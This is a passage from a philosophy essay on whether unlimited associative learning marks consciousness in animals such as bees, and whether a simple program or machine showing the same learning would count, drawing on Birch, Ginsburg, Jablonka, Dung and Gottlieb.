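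Birch also describes studies that come closer to the full set of features. In 2014 Lipp and colleagues showed people pictures, including one of a wallaby, too briefly for them to notice, and gave them an electric shock as each picture ended. Their skin responses began to show fear as soon as the picture appeared. In 2018 Scott and colleagues reported that people could link a spoken name to a picture of a profession without consciously perceiving either. The stimuli were compound and some were new to the volunteers, so if the results are sound, people can show two of the five features without awareness.

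Nobody seems to have tested the full set of features on unnoticed stimuli. In 2019 Birch knew of no study that had found second-order conditioning with such stimuli, or that had looked for it and failed to find it. The 2021 response to the commentaries notes that there is no evidence of the full set without consciousness, but that is to be expected if nobody has tested for it.

An experimenter could pair a visible square with a shock, then show brief, masked pictures before the square, without the shock, and test whether people come to fear the pictures. Birch and colleagues predict that people would not, although they might still learn to fear a masked picture that came directly before a shock. They make the same prediction for people with blindsight, who respond to things in part of their visual field that they report not seeing. A failure to learn might not be due to a lack of awareness,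 because a masked picture is also a weak signal, and the TD model learns more slowly from weak signals.

Even if people did learn from the masked pictures, consciousness might still make such learning faster or more reliable. Birch also raises the possibility that something simpler than UAL, such as second-order conditioning alone, requires consciousness. A simpler marker would make it easier to argue that snails are conscious, but it would also be easier for machines to pass, because a shorter program would be enough.

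### Only in living organisms

In their 2020 paper, Birch and colleagues claim that the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness only in the sense of "sufficiency in living organisms given the actual laws of nature". They therefore don't need to rule out imaginary creatures that behave exactly like conscious beings but feel nothing, unless the actual laws of nature allow such a living organism. If the claim about UAL is restricted in the same way, the three claims no longer conflict, because the program is not alive.

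The restriction could mean that living matter itself contributes something to consciousness. In that case the list of eight hallmarks is incomplete and should include whatever living matter adds. But Birch and colleagues could then no longer count on the agreement they hoped for, because many theories of consciousness describe what a system does without specifying what it is made of. Alternatively, the restriction might only reflect caution, since all the systems we confidently call conscious are alive. It would then leave open whether a machine with all eight hallmarks is conscious.

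The 2021 response fits the cautious reading better. Birch and colleagues discuss artefacts built partly from living cells, and they leave open what artificial UAL would require. They suggest that the answer could help explain how consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

Dung's draft paper *Consciousness without biology* argues against the stronger reading. Dung holds that the laws of nature allow some non-biological creatures to be conscious, including conventional AI systems that run on silicon. The argument treats consciousness as a natural kind, whose nature we learn gradually from the patterns it explains, and holds that we can already foresee findings that would give us reason to attribute consciousness to such creatures. Its strength depends on how confident we can be about findings nobody has made yet. Even if Dung is right that a machine could be conscious, that wouldn't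 show that the five-line program is.

### Original and derived learning

Birch and colleagues also address AI directly, using the comparison with life. A computer virus has unlimited heredity, since it copies a long string of digits that can vary in any number of ways, yet it isn't alive. This doesn't undermine unlimited heredity as a marker of life, because the virus's heredity is derived, unlike the original heredity of bacteria. Living programmers wrote the virus, and there would be no computer viruses if life had never begun.

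In the same way, they write, conscious people might build a machine that performs UAL without most of the hallmarks, but the machine's learning would derive from its builders' learning. UAL could still be a marker of how consciousness evolved, as long as UAL could not exist in a world without experiencing subjects.

This is reasonable as a claim about history. It explains why a program can't be a counterexample, but not why the program isn't conscious. "Derived" describes where a thing came from, and a derived thing could in principle be conscious. The reply also covers every machine that people will ever make, including programs that emerge from simulated evolution on a computer, so no machine could refute the marker, though evidence from people and other animals still could.

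The program's derived status doesn't remove the worry about animals, because an equally simple mechanism might have evolved in an insect that feels nothing. Ruling this out requires a reason why a programmer could produce such a mechanism but natural selection couldn't.

There is a fairly good reason to treat the model's success differently from an animal's. For the joint test, the modeller, who has all eight hallmarks of consciousness, did the binding, the integration over time and part of the evaluation in advance by listing the pattern, the gap after it and the value of illness. A bee starts with light on its eyes and chemicals on its antennae, without a list of events.

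This answer is weaker against a network that learns from raw signals. Rafiee and colleagues' recurrent networks only partly achieved this. If a small network learned to handle patterns and long gaps together from unsorted sensory input, it would no longer be true that a human had done the difficult part. Anyone who relied on the marker would have to explain why evolution could not have built a similar network in an animal without experiences.

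### What the restrictions cost

The restrictions keep the marker useful for studying evolution, but the marker no longer applies to machines. Under the restricted marker, a machine's having UAL is not evidence for or against its being conscious. Birch and colleagues already draw no conclusions from the marker about animals that lack UAL, so this is not a large change for them.

For the bee, though, limiting the marker's scope isn't enough, because the case for its consciousness depends on how likely an animal without experiences would be to have UAL. Suppose, for illustration, that before seeing any evidence we put the probability that a bee is conscious at 0.50, and that 80 per cent of conscious animals of this sort would have UAL. If only 10 per cent of the non-conscious ones would have it, finding UAL in the bee raises the probability that it is conscious to 0.89. If a simple mechanism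 could give UAL to 40 per cent of the non-conscious ones, the probability rises only to 0.67. If it could give UAL to 80 per cent of them, the probability stays at 0.50.

The program should move our estimate towards the higher percentages, but only a little, because the modeller did so much of the work.

### The architecture and the whole package

Another way to resolve the conflict between the three claims is to deny that a modest program really has UAL. In the 2021 response, Birch and colleagues proposed a minimal architecture for UAL to show how its hallmarks fit together, after one commentary had objected that they were almost unrelated. Re-entrant connections, which carry signals in both directions, link a central association unit to separate systems for the senses, movement, memory and evaluation. The architecture resembles a global workspace, the shared hub that produces consciousness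 according to some theories, except that attention is spread through the whole system and has no network of its own.

The five-line program has no such structure, so anyone who defines UAL partly by architecture can say that the program lacks it. But UAL was supposed to be detectable from behavior. If it also requires a certain internal structure, passing the five tests no longer establishes that an animal has it.

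Birch and colleagues accept that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could, in theory, also perform UAL, citing a 2019 paper by Doerig, Schurger and Herzog. Such a network can replace one with loops by using a separate copy of the units for each moment, which makes it much larger. Birch and colleagues reply that it could not realistically have evolved.

A simple recurrent network of 50 units, each connected to itself and all the others, has 2,500 connections. If it runs at five time steps per second, an hour has 18,000 steps, and a version without loops would need 900,000 units and 45 million connections to cover them. Natural selection would be unlikely to favor the larger network. This is a good argument against a network without loops in a small animal, but it doesn't count against a small network that has loops and lacks most of the hallmarks.

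The idea that the five features form a natural cluster gives a better way to tell a program from an animal. Birch and colleagues predict that a brain injury that impairs one feature will also impair others, at least to some extent. Since damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning, it should also make second-order conditioning and learning about compounds harder. In the program, deleting the gap events prevents learning across gaps but doesn't change how it handles compounds and spoiled food.

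Damaging one of a learner's abilities and then measuring the others could show whether the abilities share a mechanism or were built in separately. A recurrent network trained on all of them at once might show the same pattern as animals, because its abilities would share units. This would show only that the abilities are linked, not that the network has experiences.

### How small a hallmark can be

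The minimal architecture has at least a minimal form of each hallmark, but it isn't clear how minimal the hallmarks can be and still be jointly sufficient for consciousness. In *Perceptual awareness or phenomenal consciousness?*, Masciari and Carruthers (2021) grant that conscious humans have all eight hallmarks. But they see no agreement that all eight help to explain consciousness, or about how far each could be reduced before the set stopped being sufficient.

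They pose a dilemma for Birch and colleagues. If the project is about a kind of perceptual awareness that psychologists can describe fully from the outside, it is "worthy but dull". If it is about whether there is something it feels like to be the animal, the argument begs the question.

Birch and colleagues choose the second option. To defend their assumption, they start from human consciousness and remove whatever seems dispensable. They remove language because people who have recovered from severe language loss remember having experiences during it. They also remove inner speech and mental imagery, because some people lack mental images. There is less direct evidence about the ability to understand other minds, but they see no theoretical reason to think it matters more than language does. They say this leaves some version of the minimal architecture.

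This argument works for each feature they remove, because people who lack it can still report their experiences. It can't show how weak the remaining hallmarks may become, because no person has ever lived with only a trace of each one.

The program makes this problem worse, because a modeller could add a minimal version of every hallmark it lacks in a few more lines. One line could choose the action with the highest value, another could label the events that followed the program's own actions, and a third could ignore all but the strongest input. If minimal versions are enough, running the short program in a living organism would be enough for it to qualify, which seems absurd. Otherwise, we need to know how much more is required and whether a bee has it.

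Halina, Harrison and Klein (2022), in *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness*, make a general version of this complaint. Ginsburg and Jablonka wanted to study the origin of consciousness without first settling how it works. Halina and colleagues argue that this leaves them unable to address important edge cases or to tell properties that belong together from an arbitrary collection. A program with only token versions of the eight hallmarks is one such edge case, because without a theory of how the hallmarks produce consciousness, we cannot say what it is missing.

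### Giving the machine something to lose

In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) argue that a machine with general, open-ended learning would need the UAL architecture, and that this architecture would need an ultimate value, such as staying in existence, that gives all the machine's behavior and learning a shared context. The machine might also have to be made of soft materials that respond to many conditions around it, and its body and behavior might have to develop together in stages. They suggest that building such a machine would bring engineers closer to a sentient one.

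An ultimate value addresses a weakness of the five-line program, in which the modeller sets the worth of food and illness separately. Food is valuable to an animal because it helps keep it alive, and it is worth less just after a meal. Robinson and Berridge's rats changed their attitude to the salt lever as soon as their bodies needed salt.

A crude version of this is easy to build. Suppose a robot's only built-in goal is to keep its battery full. If the battery is at 20 per cent and a charger can add 30 points, the charger's worth is 0.3. At 90 per cent, the charger can add only 10 points, so its worth is 0.1. The program could calculate the worth of anything else that affects the battery in the same way, so a modeller would not need to enter it.

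Robot vacuum cleaners already return to their docks when their batteries run low, and Droege and colleagues use them as an example of machines that feel no pain. Bronfman and colleagues must therefore mean something richer than a battery gauge by "ultimate value", since it has to shape everything the machine learns. Deciding how rich it must be is the same problem as deciding how minimal a hallmark can be.

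Their position is also in some tension with the reply about derived learning, according to which a machine might have UAL without most of the hallmarks. They hold that general learning in a machine requires the architecture, so finding such learning would be some evidence that the machine has much of what an animal has. Ginsburg and Jablonka co-wrote both papers, but Birch co-wrote only the one about derived learning, and in 2021 the three said that they don't agree on everything.

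Bronfman and colleagues also assumed in 2021 that no one had built a machine with general learning. Today's general-purpose language models make that assumption harder to hold. Either those models don't learn in this general way, or a machine can do so without soft materials, staged development or, as far as anyone can tell, a concern for its own survival.

### Which theories support the marker

The first step of the marker argument depends on researchers agreeing on what is enough for consciousness. Birch and colleagues expected near-agreement, but Gottlieb argues that only a few theories would treat unlimited associative learning (UAL) as evidence of consciousness.

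Gottlieb holds that evidence for consciousness must have an explanatory connection to it, so a high probability of consciousness given the marker is not enough. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills will almost certainly not become pregnant, but the pills are not evidence of that, because they have nothing to do with the reason. Gottlieb focuses on trace conditioning, which he takes to require global access to the stimulus, and asks which theories give global access that kind of connection to consciousness.

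| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Is the minimal architecture enough? (Birch and colleagues) | Does global access count as evidence? (Gottlieb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Attention brings it into a shared workspace | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent processing | Signals return from later to earlier stages of perception | Yes | No, because access and experience can come apart |
| Integrated information | The system's information forms a unified whole | Yes, if the system evolved | Doubtful |
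| Midbrain | The midbrain, or an equivalent, models the animal in its surroundings | Yes | No |
| Higher-order thought | The subject has a thought about its own state | No | No |

Gottlieb illustrates the disagreement with higher-order theories using a 2022 study in which fruit flies learned across gaps of up to 20 seconds. On a higher-order thought theory, a fly would also need concepts of itself and of its own mental states to be conscious, and there is no evidence that insects have either. Birch and colleagues reject such theories. They ask which color a person experiences when the person sees a blue sky but thinks they are seeing a red one. If it is blue, the thought seems to play no role in the experience. If it is red, experience could be no more detailed than thought, but people can see far more shades than they have concepts for.

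For the theories in the middle of the table, whether an animal with the minimal architecture would be conscious is a separate question from whether its learning is evidence of consciousness, and the answers differ. On the recurrent processing theory, the animal would be conscious because its senses would have feedback connections, not because it would have global access. Gottlieb concludes that, on this theory, the animal's learning is no evidence of its consciousness.

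It seems that an ability can be evidence of consciousness even if neither causes the other. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because low air pressure is behind both. In the same way, feedback in the senses might produce both experience and the ability to recognise compounds. Gottlieb considers an indirect connection of this kind and doubts that it would work if very different structures can produce consciousness. That doubt matters less for bees if they turn out to use feedback similar to ours, but finding out whether they do requires evidence about brains as well as learning tests.

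The philosopher Carlos Montemayor objects that attention explains UAL, and that the kinds of attention involved can all work unconsciously. People with blindsight, for instance, can direct attention to places where they report seeing nothing. Birch and colleagues reply that attention alone isn't enough to tell one new compound from another, which is a matter of perception, and that nobody has shown the complete set of components working without consciousness. The evidence from people partly supports both sides, since some of the components work without awareness in some experiments, but the complete set remains untested.

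None of this helps a defender of the marker who wants to exclude machines. Global workspace theory supports the marker better than the other theories do, but it doesn't require a living organism if the workspace's function is what matters. Someone who accepts the marker because of that theory therefore has some reason to take a machine with a real workspace seriously as a candidate for consciousness.

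### Tests that a machine can pass for the wrong reason

Dung (2023), in *Tests of Animal Consciousness are Tests of Machine Consciousness*, doesn't accept that tests for animals can't tell us anything about machines. Dung agrees that non-conscious machines can pass many, perhaps all, proposed tests by ad hoc means. In the philosophy of science, an ad hoc hypothesis is one that somebody adds to a theory only to save it from a failed prediction. Similarly, an ad hoc machine has an ability because somebody built it in to pass the test.

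The five-line program fits this description in the joint test, because the modeller listed "gap after XY" as an event only after seeing the program fail without it. The multiplication that makes a program look distracted also fits it. A recurrent network that learns to bridge gaps only because this reduces its prediction errors is much less ad hoc.

Dung proposes that we treat a machine as conscious if it is not ad hoc and meets two further conditions. It must show a cluster of the abilities that consciousness makes easier in people, and masking must be able to selectively switch off that cluster. It must also reproduce human behavior in experiments where one treatment affects one ability but not another, and a different treatment does the reverse.

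Masking rules out the simplest programs. The five-line program learns nothing about an event that is hidden from it, whereas people still show simple forms of learning about stimuli they haven't noticed. But a modeller could write a program that stores a plain value for every input and stores what an input leads to only when that input is strong. Weak inputs would then support first-order conditioning but not sensory preconditioning or quick revaluation, much as Birch and colleagues predict for unnoticed stimuli in people. Only someone who knew why the modeller had added the threshold would recognise it as ad hoc.

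Dung's test therefore depends on a machine's history, as the distinction between original and derived learning does. But Birch and colleagues set a machine's learning aside because people made the machine, whereas Dung sets it aside only if people built in the abilities that the test looks for. On Dung's account, a machine that acquired the whole cluster while learning to do something else would have a claim to be conscious, even though its learning would still derive from its conscious makers.
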